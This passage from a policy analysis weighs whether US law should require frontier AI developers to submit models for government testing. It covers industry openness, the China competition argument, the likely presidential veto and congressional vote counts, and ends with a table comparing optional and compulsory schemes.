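Developers might also become less open. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers deep access in 2025, but companies have less reason to volunteer such access when a finding can stop a launch, and their lawyers may limit what engineers say. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice made a related objection to the June draft, warning that its audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk.

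A law can require some of this access. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have let officials demand code, training data and model weights. Evaluators inside a company can also see things the company might not volunteer. But a law can't make an engineer suggest a test that nobody else has thought of. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting developers from fines for flaws they report promptly, as the FAA does for pilots.

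In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups argued that voluntary openness is worth less than its defenders claim because companies decide how far it goes. They said audits should be mandatory and independent. The two companies that gave access in 2025 chose to cooperate, so their example is weak evidence of what a reluctant company would share.

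### Losing ground to China

The Trump administration's main concern is that American companies would slow down and lose their lead over China. How much of it they would lose depends on whether the law delays training or only release. While the government reviews a finished model, its developer can keep training the next one, so a 30-day review costs sales but not necessarily technical progress. MONITOR's licence could work this way if reviews were quick.

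Amodei proposes that developers wait before using a new model to help build its successor, which would delay development itself. In the worst case, a developer would lose the full 90 days with each generation of models while its Chinese competitors lost nothing, and a lead of four to seven months would disappear after two or three generations. The real loss would be smaller, since engineers could keep working with older models, and Chinese developers that learn from American models would slow down too. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

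The argument about China is therefore much stronger against limits on development than against a duty to submit finished models. A domestic law also doesn't have to cover Chinese developers to be useful, because defenders could use the months before Chinese open-weight models catch up.

### The president's veto

Even a well-designed bill may fail because Trump can veto it. In February the White House told Utah Republicans that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made developers publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Since the White House opposed a Republican's bill that didn't even require government testing, Trump would probably veto MONITOR.

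According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so supporters would then need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

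Many Republicans could agree on something narrower than a licence. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor when it was introduced. Congress could also put a testing duty into a large spending or defence bill that Trump wants to sign. AP reports that the September accord did not rule out future regulation, and Trump's officials have already stopped one company's products and held back another's. He might accept a law that gave his administration clearer powers, though he might object if it had to publish its reasons.

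A law that required developers to submit models, and let the government block them only for specific, documented dangers, would be easier to pass than MONITOR and would depend less on immature tests. Testers would still need more money. The table shows how far mandatory submission alone would fix each fault.

| Fault | Optional scheme | Compulsory scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent developers | Any developer can decline, and Meta has no known testing agreement | Mostly fixed for American companies if the penalty is large enough; Chinese developers can still publish weights first |
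| Missed models | The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models and reaches in-house models late | Depends on the law: SAFE covers internal use, but a computing threshold misses efficient models |
| Test error | A wrong result can mislead everyone, but the developer still decides on release | Just as likely, and it can block a safe model or approve a dangerous one |
| Secrecy | The government withholds both the benchmark and the framework | The law is public, but tests and results can stay secret |
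| Weak testers | They miss flaws, and the developer can launch without waiting | They miss the same flaws, and a backlog can hold up launches until Congress pays for more staff |
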